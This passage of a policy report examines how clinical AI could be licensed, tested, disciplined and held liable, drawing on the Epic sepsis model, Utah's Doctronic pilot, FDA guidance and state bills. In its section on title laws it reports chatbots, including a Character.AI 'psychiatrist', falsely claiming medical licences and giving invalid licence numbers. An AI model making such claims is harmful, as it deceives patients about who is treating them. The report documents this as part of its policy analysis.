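Under the earlier text of the FDA's guidance (2024), a company will probably need a new application if a change listed in its plan fails its tests or is tested by another method. Most changes to the plan itself will probably need one too. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the agency can respond with seizure or an injunction.

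These plans suit a tool with one measurable task. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, asked how specific the plans could be for generative mental-health devices and what limits they should place on automatic updates. Retraining a chatbot can change its answers on thousands of subjects at once, and its maker would have to guess beforehand which subjects to test.

### When another company changes the model

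A change control plan assumes that the device maker controls the changes. Suppose a clinic's triage chatbot runs on another firm's language model, and an update from that firm makes the model better at programming but more likely to refuse medical questions. The chatbot's maker could not have listed this change in advance, and may not know how the model was retrained. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists refusals, content policies and version control among the safety-critical features that a base model can affect, while the device maker has little access to information about that model.

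The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026), a discussion paper that makes no policy, asks how device makers should detect and respond to updates to base models. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods. The FDA paper also suggests that base-model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including commitments to give notice of updates. The filing would not approve the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to test the finished product. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA as acknowledging that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

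Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, advises companies to negotiate a fixed version of the model and advance notice of changes. This gives them time to test an update, but only while the developer keeps the old version running. Innolitics has also proposed re-running a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes. If an update breaks 1% of answers, a set of 300 varied cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. However, a language model's answers may vary from night to night without an update, so a single different answer is weak evidence of one. If the alarm is sensitive enough to go off wrongly on 5% of nights, staff will investigate about 18 false alarms a year.

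### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill quickly. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies records software to hospitals, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gave each patient a risk score every 15 minutes, and hospitals could alert staff when the score was high. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, meaning a 76% to 83% chance that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who does not.

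*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alert might have helped.

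The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from different definitions of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the federal one and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used an imprecise definition. The model had probably not got worse, and may never have been much good at the job Michigan needed it to do.

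The model's performance also depended on the hospital. In a later study of nine hospitals, it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A national licence based on any one of these results would have misled many hospitals.

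Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can adapt to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four systems that had done so. It beat the first version at all of them, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. It still behaved differently from place to place:

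| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. The last row covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic warns that the model's scores are unreliable for these patients, so the AUROCs exclude them, though hospitals still have to treat them.

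Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran the second version silently at a group of hospitals in Massachusetts (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). On the same patients, its AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. A licence requiring an AUROC of 0.9 would mean little unless it also specified the definition of sepsis.

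They also checked the score every week and found no decline, but the study lasted less than six months, so gradual decline is still a reasonable worry. The first version's weights never changed, but it used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, so its scores would mean something different if doctors began prescribing antibiotics earlier or less often. Decline is also hard to measure once a system is in use, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the usual research definition counts those orders as evidence of infection. The model would then look accurate partly because staff had responded to it. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed steady after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely.

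By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the first. The Michigan results had been public for four years. A licence with an expiry date would have made those hospitals either show that the old model worked for their patients or stop using it.

### What a renewal should test

The yearly benchmarks that Bressman and colleagues propose would help only if the questions changed, because an unaltered model should get about the same score on last year's exam even if new drugs or guidelines have since made some of its answers wrong. A fixed renewal date is therefore useful for testing new medical knowledge. To check whether an update has broken something, examiners should repeat the old test each time the model changes, which may be far more often than once a year.

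Makers may train their models for a published test, and according to the FDA's discussion paper, such tests also lose their value once most models do well on them. Examiners could look for signs of such training by giving a model both published and new questions. If it got 95% of the published ones right and 85% of the new ones, the new questions might be harder, so practising doctors should take both sets too. A gap that appeared only for the model would suggest it had learned the published questions.

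The new questions are hard to keep secret if the model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer could save the questions for the next round of training. The authority would need to test a copy on its own computers or use each question only once.

Renewal should also draw on the system's record in use. Incident reports help reveal new kinds of fault, but they are a poor measure of how common faults are, because a company that looks harder for mistakes will report more of them. Having clinicians check a random sample of cases gives a better estimate if the sample is large enough. Suppose a service handles 10,000 cases a month, clinicians check 500 of them, and the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. They would expect to find ten errors a month instead of five. An alarm set at ten errors would catch the change in its first month only slightly more than half the time. Pooling three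 months of checks, with an alarm at 23 errors, would catch it about nine times in ten, but patients would be exposed to the higher error rate for longer.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The consultancy Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because a study before release covers only one version, frozen months before launch. That is a good point, although its clients would also save money. The first Epic model shows the risk of relying on monitoring alone, since many hospitals kept using it after researchers had published its failures. The FDA might also lack the power to require this monitoring. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the agency's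 ideas for oversight after release may need new legal authority, and says it has been reluctant in practice to make such a trade for other devices.

### Disciplining a model

Medical boards' disciplinary measures work differently on software than on doctors. Probation gives a doctor time to show that her conduct has improved, but a model will keep making the same mistakes unless somebody repairs it. Probation for a model therefore has to mean that people go back to checking its decisions while the developer works on the fault. Nolla's agreement in Utah requires this after a severe adverse event.

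An authority can order a patch, but a patch is also an untested update. Restoring the last version that passed may be a safer immediate step, though a medical board has no equivalent option for a surgeon who develops a tremor. Restoring a version requires the developer to keep old versions in working order, and the old version may have faults that its replacement was meant to fix. The authority can also narrow the system's scope, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways, provided that the system can recognise the new boundary.

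Suspending a doctor affects her own patients, but suspending a model that runs on a company's servers stops every copy at once, so all its users are protected from the fault and lose the service. If a company renews 100,000 prescriptions a year, a 30-day suspension would send about 8,200 requests elsewhere, some of them from people who have no regular doctor. Even imperfect software can become hard to remove. Wong and colleagues could not run both sepsis models silently for comparison because the hospitals depended on them for patient care. An authority should therefore ask for a closure plan before it grants the licence. A prescription service, for example, could stop approving renewals but keep passing requests to physicians, starting with those for drugs that are dangerous to stop suddenly.

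Suspending a model's licence does not stop every copy from being used if hospitals run the software themselves or if anyone can download the weights. The authority would have to order each clinic to stop using it and check that it had. After a revocation, a company can also release a slightly altered model under a new name, whereas a doctor who loses her licence is still the same person when she applies again. Applicants should therefore have to disclose which earlier models theirs came from. If the fault lies in a base model, the authority also needs to warn the other companies that build on it.

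### Who pays for a mistake

Bressman and colleagues would shift liability to a system's developer as the system gained autonomy. In Dattani's summary, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for restricted or high-risk functions. The developer would be responsible, including for malpractice, where a model had some autonomy over lower-risk functions. This is sensible because whoever makes a decision should be accountable for it.

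Liability could still fall on the wrong party. Suppose a doctor reviews 500 AI renewals a day, 1% of them are wrong, and she catches four out of five of the errors. She would let through one bad renewal a day and be liable for it, although she didn't build the model and had little time to check its work. The developer would also have a reason to keep describing its product as supervised. An authority could reduce this problem by using logs of what reviewers do to judge how autonomous the product is, as Hsu and colleagues suggest for banks. It would also have to decide which developer pays when one company makes the base model and another makes the finished product.

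Utah has promised not to discipline Doctronic's named prescribers merely for relying on the AI. Malpractice claims are separate from discipline, so the promise would not by itself stop an injured patient from suing the doctor or the company.

Bressman and colleagues expect clear liability rules to make a working insurance market for AI possible, which implies that they did not think one existed in late 2025. Insuring AI is also difficult because a single fault can injure many patients. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 doctors, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million claim. It expects ten claims a year and will usually get between four and 16. Now suppose one model treats all of their patients and has a 1% chance a year of developing a fault that injures 1,000 of them. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad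 one. It would have to hold large reserves or cap the policy, and a cap could leave patients without full compensation.

### Whether discipline can deter anyone

One objection to licensing machines is that discipline works partly through fear. A tired doctor may check a dose twice because a mistake could end her career, but a model has no career to lose, and a board's investigation will not make it more careful. The usual reply is that suspension can deter its maker, since a suspended product earns nothing.

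This reply is mostly right, but fear has to affect a company earlier than it affects a doctor. A doctor can be more careful with the patient in front of her, whereas a company has to act when it designs, tests and monitors the system. A company interested only in money will do so only if the expected penalty exceeds the cost. If a repair costs $5 million and the authority has a one-in-ten chance of discovering the fault, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million.

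Heavy penalties also give companies a reason to hide faults, as Cruise did when it left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its crash report. An authority could punish concealment much more severely than an honestly reported error. Public criticism may also prompt improvements. Epic released its improved sepsis model the year after the Michigan study, though the study may not have been the reason.

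Deterrence is weakest for a small company with one product and few assets, because it can close instead of paying. The authority could require such a company to buy insurance or deposit money before its system treats anyone. It could also suspend the system, which would prevent further harm to patients even if the company were not deterred.

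## Who could certify, and with what powers

Several kinds of body could claim the job of certifying an AI system that renews prescriptions, because the system is partly a product and partly a practitioner. A state medical board can suspend a doctor's licence, but a software company has no medical licence to suspend. The FDA can keep a medical device off the market, but it doesn't decide who may practise medicine.

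| Body | Legal power today | Reach | Strongest expertise | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Authorises devices and can go to court to stop them | United States | Testing products | Taxpayers and makers' fees |
| EASA (European aviation) | Certifies and grounds aircraft | EU and four neighbours | Safety engineering | Industry fees and EU funds |
| State medical board | Disciplines doctors, though some boards only advise | One state | Judging doctors' conduct | Mostly licence fees |
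| Proposed federal office | None until Congress acts | United States | Depends on whom it hires | Developers' fees |
| EU notified body | Issues and withdraws certificates | EU | Checking designs against standards | The maker that hires it |
| Private accreditor | Grants and withdraws accreditation | Wherever customers want it | Auditing procedures | The organisation it inspects |
| Hospital committee | Can switch a system off on site | One hospital | Its own patients | The hospital |
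| Sandbox office | Waives state rules for one product, for up to three years in Utah | One state | AI technology | The state |

### Product regulators

The FDA has an advantage because Congress has already given it authority over medical devices nationwide. Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* summarises an October 2025 report that recommended expanding the agency's role in health AI. But federal law bars the FDA from interfering with how doctors use legally marketed devices, so the agency is badly placed to decide which clinician should supervise a system or what the system may do at a particular clinic.

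Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal, early advocates of treating clinical AI like a clinician, called the FDA's device rules "ill equipped" to evaluate generative AI in practice. Patel ran the agency's digital health work before he joined Google, so he knows the rules, but his employer would also be subject to whatever replaced them.

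The FDA may also have power that it has chosen not to use. Some experts think Doctronic's refill system is a medical device that needs the agency's permission. The company's executives would not say whether they had asked for it. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, has more experience of saying no to a powerful company. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, it ran its own review and test flights, and let the aircraft return to service about two months after the American regulator did. Its powers over machine learning are much less developed, because its AI guidance is not yet binding.

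### Utah's medical board and its AI office

Professional boards know what good care looks like, but Utah's board had little power over software. Its chair, the family physician Alan Smith, told Perrone that he and his colleagues learned of the Doctronic pilot from news reports when it launched in January 2026. He said they were "essentially told: 'Yes this is going on,'" and had no say in it.

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, eight physicians and three physician assistants, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Perrone's article places the letter in March. The members argued that every refill is a clinical decision, because somebody has to check the dose, the side effects, any new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without that check, patients could stay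 on an outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that the state had not consulted the board, and wrote that AI and "other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to protect patients.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the directors of the AI office and the licensing division pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and suggested many changes, and that the state had no financial interest in the outcome. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and warned in a footnote that writing such letters outside a public meeting sidestepped the purpose of the open-meetings law. They also invited the board to review the pilot's data and comment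 on future proposals.

The board's complaint about consultation is stronger than its claim about refills, because busy clinics often approve refills with little individual review. The board licenses doctors and could have told the state which refills worried it before any patient used the system.

The pilot had two official signatures, but the approval had limited independence because both offices belong to Utah's Department of Commerce. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the AI office can waive a rule only if the head of the relevant agency agrees, and for doctors that agency is the department's licensing division. The AI office has to foster innovation as well as protect the public, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes the sandbox as a programme to "clear regulatory hurdles". According to Perrone, five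 AI specialists oversaw the refill programme in July, and none was a doctor.

In a letter, Public Citizen (2026) supported the board, arguing that the AI office is not a medical licensing authority and should defer to one. Robert Steinbrook, who signed the letter, had also co-written the ranking that showed large differences in how often state boards discipline doctors. If every state deferred to its board on AI, protection for patients would probably vary just as widely.

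The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and comments on new proposals, but the board still has no veto. The office now calls the disagreement "a feature of the arrangement rather than a problem with it". *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three more pilots in October, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (Hooper Lundy & Bookman, 2026) suggests that similar disputes may follow in Arizona, Delaware and Texas.

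A limited veto might have worked better. Under it, the board could keep a pilot under full physician review until the state published its evidence, but could not ban the product. Doctors would then have a check on the AI office, but they couldn't use it to keep a competitor out for good.

### Proposed federal offices

Bressman and colleagues would put a new federal digital licensing board in charge. According to Penn LDI, the FDA would still assess models before release, selected hospitals would run the supervised stage, and state medical boards could handle oversight and discipline afterwards. This plan draws on people who already know the work, but it could slow investigations, because a state board would have to decide what went wrong while the FDA held the technical file and a hospital held the patient's records.

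Bergman and his co-authors want a single Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department. Bergman told Penn LDI that it should certify autonomous clinical AI against a real performance standard, and that states should have to accept its certificates. Existing bodies, including the one that accredits residency programmes, would help set the benchmarks. Developers could consult the office before applying, and their fees would fund it. Congress would have to pass a law to create the office.

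Charging developers fees wouldn't necessarily make the office lenient. Device makers already pay the FDA, but they can't take an application to a rival reviewer if they dislike the answer. A greater danger is that companies expect speed in return for their money. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems, although the agency disputed their analysis. The new office might also depend on a handful of companies for its income. An annual levy on every licence holder would be steadier than a fee for each application, and would pay for monitoring in years with few new products.

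### Certifiers that the maker hires

Private firms do much of Europe's product certification. A national authority approves a firm as a "notified body", and a manufacturer then chooses one and pays it to assess a product. Several of the German TÜV companies do this work. Under the EU's AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for other high-risk systems. The notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. It may not work as a consultant for the companies it assesses.

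Under the EU's AI Act, companies will assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, including software that sorts job applications. Outside assessors will mainly check some biometric systems and AI in products that already need a notified body, such as many medical devices. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

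The Joint Commission, a private body that hospitals pay to inspect them, accredits most American hospitals, and Medicare accepts its accreditation in place of a government inspection. Working with an industry coalition, it published guidance on using AI in September 2025 and announced plans for a voluntary certificate. But accreditation seems to be a weak guarantee of good results. A 2018 *BMJ* study by Lam and colleagues compared about 4,400 hospitals and found that death rates were not significantly lower at privately accredited hospitals than at those inspected by state agencies. An AI certificate that mostly checked paperwork could easily have the same weakness.

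Hospitals' own AI committees can test a system on the patients it will treat, which no national body can do for them. But a hospital that expects the software to save money has a financial interest in approving it, and a small hospital may have nobody who can analyse the results. Committees may also soon have less information about the systems they assess. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that from 28 December a federal rule will stop requiring certified health-record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs.

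### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known failure of delegated certification comes from aviation. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so for decades it has let manufacturers' employees approve some of the work on its behalf, while the manufacturers pay their salaries.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail's control surface about four times as far. An international panel later found that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked to judge it independently, partly because Boeing had spread the information over several documents. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and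 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

A US House committee reported in 2020 that many Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had felt caught between their two roles. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of them said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. After the committee's report, Congress gave the FAA more control over who could do this work and made it illegal for managers to interfere.

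Delegation was only part of the problem. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, and the agency still let the planes keep flying. The case shows how a certifier can lose track of a design that changes during the review, and AI models change far more often than aircraft do. It doesn't show how often delegation fails, since manufacturers' employees have also approved parts of many aircraft that turned out to be very safe.

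An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a way to keep private auditors honest. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

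A licensing authority could do the same with AI by collecting a fee from each developer, choosing the testing firm by lot and repeating some of the tests itself. This might be difficult at first, because few firms can test clinical AI and some of them will also want consulting work from the developers. But Utah could easily start with the physicians Doctronic currently employs to review its renewals.

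### Bills that would license AI

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress, would let AI prescribe drugs. Federal law requires a prescription to come from a practitioner licensed by law to administer the drug. The bill would count an AI system as such a practitioner if a state had authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system. Either the state or the FDA could therefore prevent a system from prescribing. The bill doesn't specify an examination or supervised practice. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

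Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced their own bills to license AI medical services, Perrone reports. The Cicero Institute's model act of August 2026, meant for such legislatures, would set up a nine-member advisory board with four health professionals, one member of the public, and four people with expertise in fields such as AI, ethics or health technology. The governor could dismiss any member at will. The director of the state's licensing division would make the final decisions.

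The director would need the agreement of at least six of the nine board members to impose a significant new restriction on AI services. The director would also need substantial evidence of a risk to patients and would have to choose the least restrictive remedy. Relaxing a rule would require no special majority. Other licensing boards could not restrict a licensed AI service or punish doctors for using one lawfully.

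The model act also weakens its own trial period, whose limits on places and patient numbers would not apply to several "high-need" groups, including people with multiple chronic conditions, if the patient consented and a physician referred them. These patients may benefit most from easier access to care, but they also tend to take more drugs, so a system that misses a drug interaction could do them the most harm.

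A version of the text has appeared as ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*. ALEC circulates model bills among conservative state legislators, so other states may soon consider it.

Utah is drafting a more cautious law. According to Nonalgorithmic, the state's AI office published the draft on 24 November 2026 and asked for comments. The draft would allow a system to act before a clinician's review only under a sandbox agreement. A review would count only if a clinician assessed each output for the individual patient before it was delivered, and was free to reject it. Checking a sample or checking afterwards would not count, so the later phases of Utah's own pilots would be treated as unreviewed care. Each hospital would have to record which version of every AI tool it runs, which patients the tool is for and who may act on its output. The state would enforce this through the hospital's licence.

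The draft would make the sandbox the only route to autonomous care, but under current law a sandbox agreement can last at most three years, including extensions. Utah's legislature will eventually have to create a permanent licence or stop the services that have passed their trials.

### Laws that reserve work and titles

Many states already have laws that could stop an AI system from practising. Some of these laws reserve a kind of work for licensed people, and others protect a title. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) illustrates the difference with software engineers in Canada. Every province and territory restricts who may use the title "software engineer", but they differ in how they regulate the work, which overlaps with ordinary software development.

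NiFhaolain and colleagues would license a person instead of the machine. A professional "AI Architect" would have to sign off on certain systems, and could face discipline or a negligence claim for signing off carelessly. An employer could not dismiss the architect for refusing to sign. This protection would have helped Boeing's engineers, whose managers could pressure them. It is less clear what an architect could honestly vouch for in a large language model, since no one can yet trace most of its answers to a cause.

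Several states allow only people to provide therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Since January 2026, California has instead prohibited AI products from using words that imply care from a licensed professional, and its professional boards can enforce the rule.

Pennsylvania used an older law when its Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies on 1 May 2026. The company's site, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented characters. Axios' *Shapiro sues AI chatbot over medical advice* (2026) describes one character, a psychiatrist named "Emilie", who had more than 45,000 interactions with users. According to the lawsuit, Emilie claimed to have a medical degree, seven years of practice and a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number. Fortune (2026) reported that the state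 called the case the first enforcement action of its kind by a governor.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on a law that makes it illegal to practise medicine, or offer to, without a licence. The board doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured, which helps it act early, but it must persuade the court that the company is practising medicine when a fictional character gives advice. The Commonwealth notes that users can create their own characters on the site. The company may therefore argue that it didn't write Emilie's claims. It also tells users that the characters are fictional, but a false licence number makes that warning easier to forget.

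A month after the lawsuit, White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* that chatbots on five other sites had also given a journalist false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked. A board that sues one company at a time will struggle to keep up. It would be simpler to require every such service to stop its chatbots from claiming to hold a medical licence, and developers can test for such claims with a few hundred prompts.

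### Whether licensing protects patients or incumbents

Economists have criticised licensing for decades because it limits competition. A White House review in 2015 found that stricter licensing came with higher prices in nine of eleven studies, but with better quality in only two of twelve. Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that stricter state limits on how independently nurse practitioners could work raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%. They found no sign that the limits reduced infant deaths or malpractice premiums.

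Boards made up mostly of practitioners also have a reason to keep others out. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists when it told people without a dental licence to stop whitening teeth. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that such a board can face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises it. A medical board that ordered AI companies out of the market could face similar claims.

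The strongest reply is that licensing has sometimes saved lives. Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that when American states and cities began requiring licences for midwives in the early twentieth century, maternal deaths fell by roughly 7%. Giving nurse practitioners more freedom has also sometimes led to worse results. Chan and Chen (2022) found that in the emergency departments of the veterans' health system, patients treated by nurse practitioners stayed 11% longer and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions afterwards than patients treated by physicians.

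These results are compatible if the value of a licence depends on the work. A child's check-up follows a routine, while an emergency patient may have almost anything. This is a good argument for letting AI do simple, reversible tasks with few formalities and setting much stricter requirements for emergency diagnosis.

Existing laws mostly stop software from practising medicine, so a licence would let AI systems compete with doctors. But it could also make it harder for small AI companies to compete with large ones. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, the 4,000 hours needed to review 48,000 prescription renewals would cost $600,000. Google could easily afford that, but a start-up might not be able to. An authority could reduce this barrier by running shared trials and charging small companies less, as long as it didn't lower the safety standard.

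Delay can also harm patients. Axios quotes a prediction by Emanuel and his co-authors that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical tasks by 2030. If so, every year of unnecessary restrictions will leave some patients with worse care. The Cicero Institute adds that people will use AI for their health anyway, so making licences hard to get may only push them towards unregulated chatbots. This is already happening to some extent. But in the Oxford trial, people with a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than people without one, so easier access alone may not improve their health.

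### Federal or state control

American states license doctors, and the federal government regulates medical products. Courts still give states a lot of room to control medical practice. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that a federal appeals court let New Jersey require its own licence for out-of-state doctors who consult with patients by video. The court saw the rule as part of a centuries-old tradition and did not apply the strictest free-speech test. After that ruling, a company running a medical chatbot from California would probably find it harder to argue that its advice is merely speech.

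A state can't waive federal law. Utah's agreements cover only state rules, and each prescription still goes out under a licensed physician's name. If the FDA decided that Doctronic needed device approval, Utah's permission would not protect the company.

State control lets legislatures learn from one another. Omaar's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* recommends Utah's sandbox to other states because it lets patients use new tools while the state limits the risk. A mistake by Utah would also harm fewer people than a mistake by a national office. But states were considering more than 250 health AI bills by mid-2026, according to Penn LDI, and Bressman warns that the resulting patchwork of laws will serve neither patients nor developers well. It could also weaken protections in stricter states. Under the Cicero Institute's model act, a state would have to license an AI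 service that another state had already licensed, unless it could show, for example, that the other state's rules protected patients materially less. Companies would have good reason to apply first wherever approval was easiest.

The most sensible division of powers is probably close to Bergman's, with one national test of competence and state rules on supervision. States should also be able to suspend a system without waiting for the federal government to act. Bergman points out that an executive order could not impose this arrangement on the states, because only Congress can override their laws.

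Medicare may have a large influence before Congress settles any of this. Senator Bill Cassidy's draft bill, which was open for comment until 1 December 2026, would have the programme test payments for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. Medicare could attach conditions to these payments, such as independent testing and monthly reports of errors. Few hospitals would buy a system that did not meet these conditions, even in a state with no licensing law.
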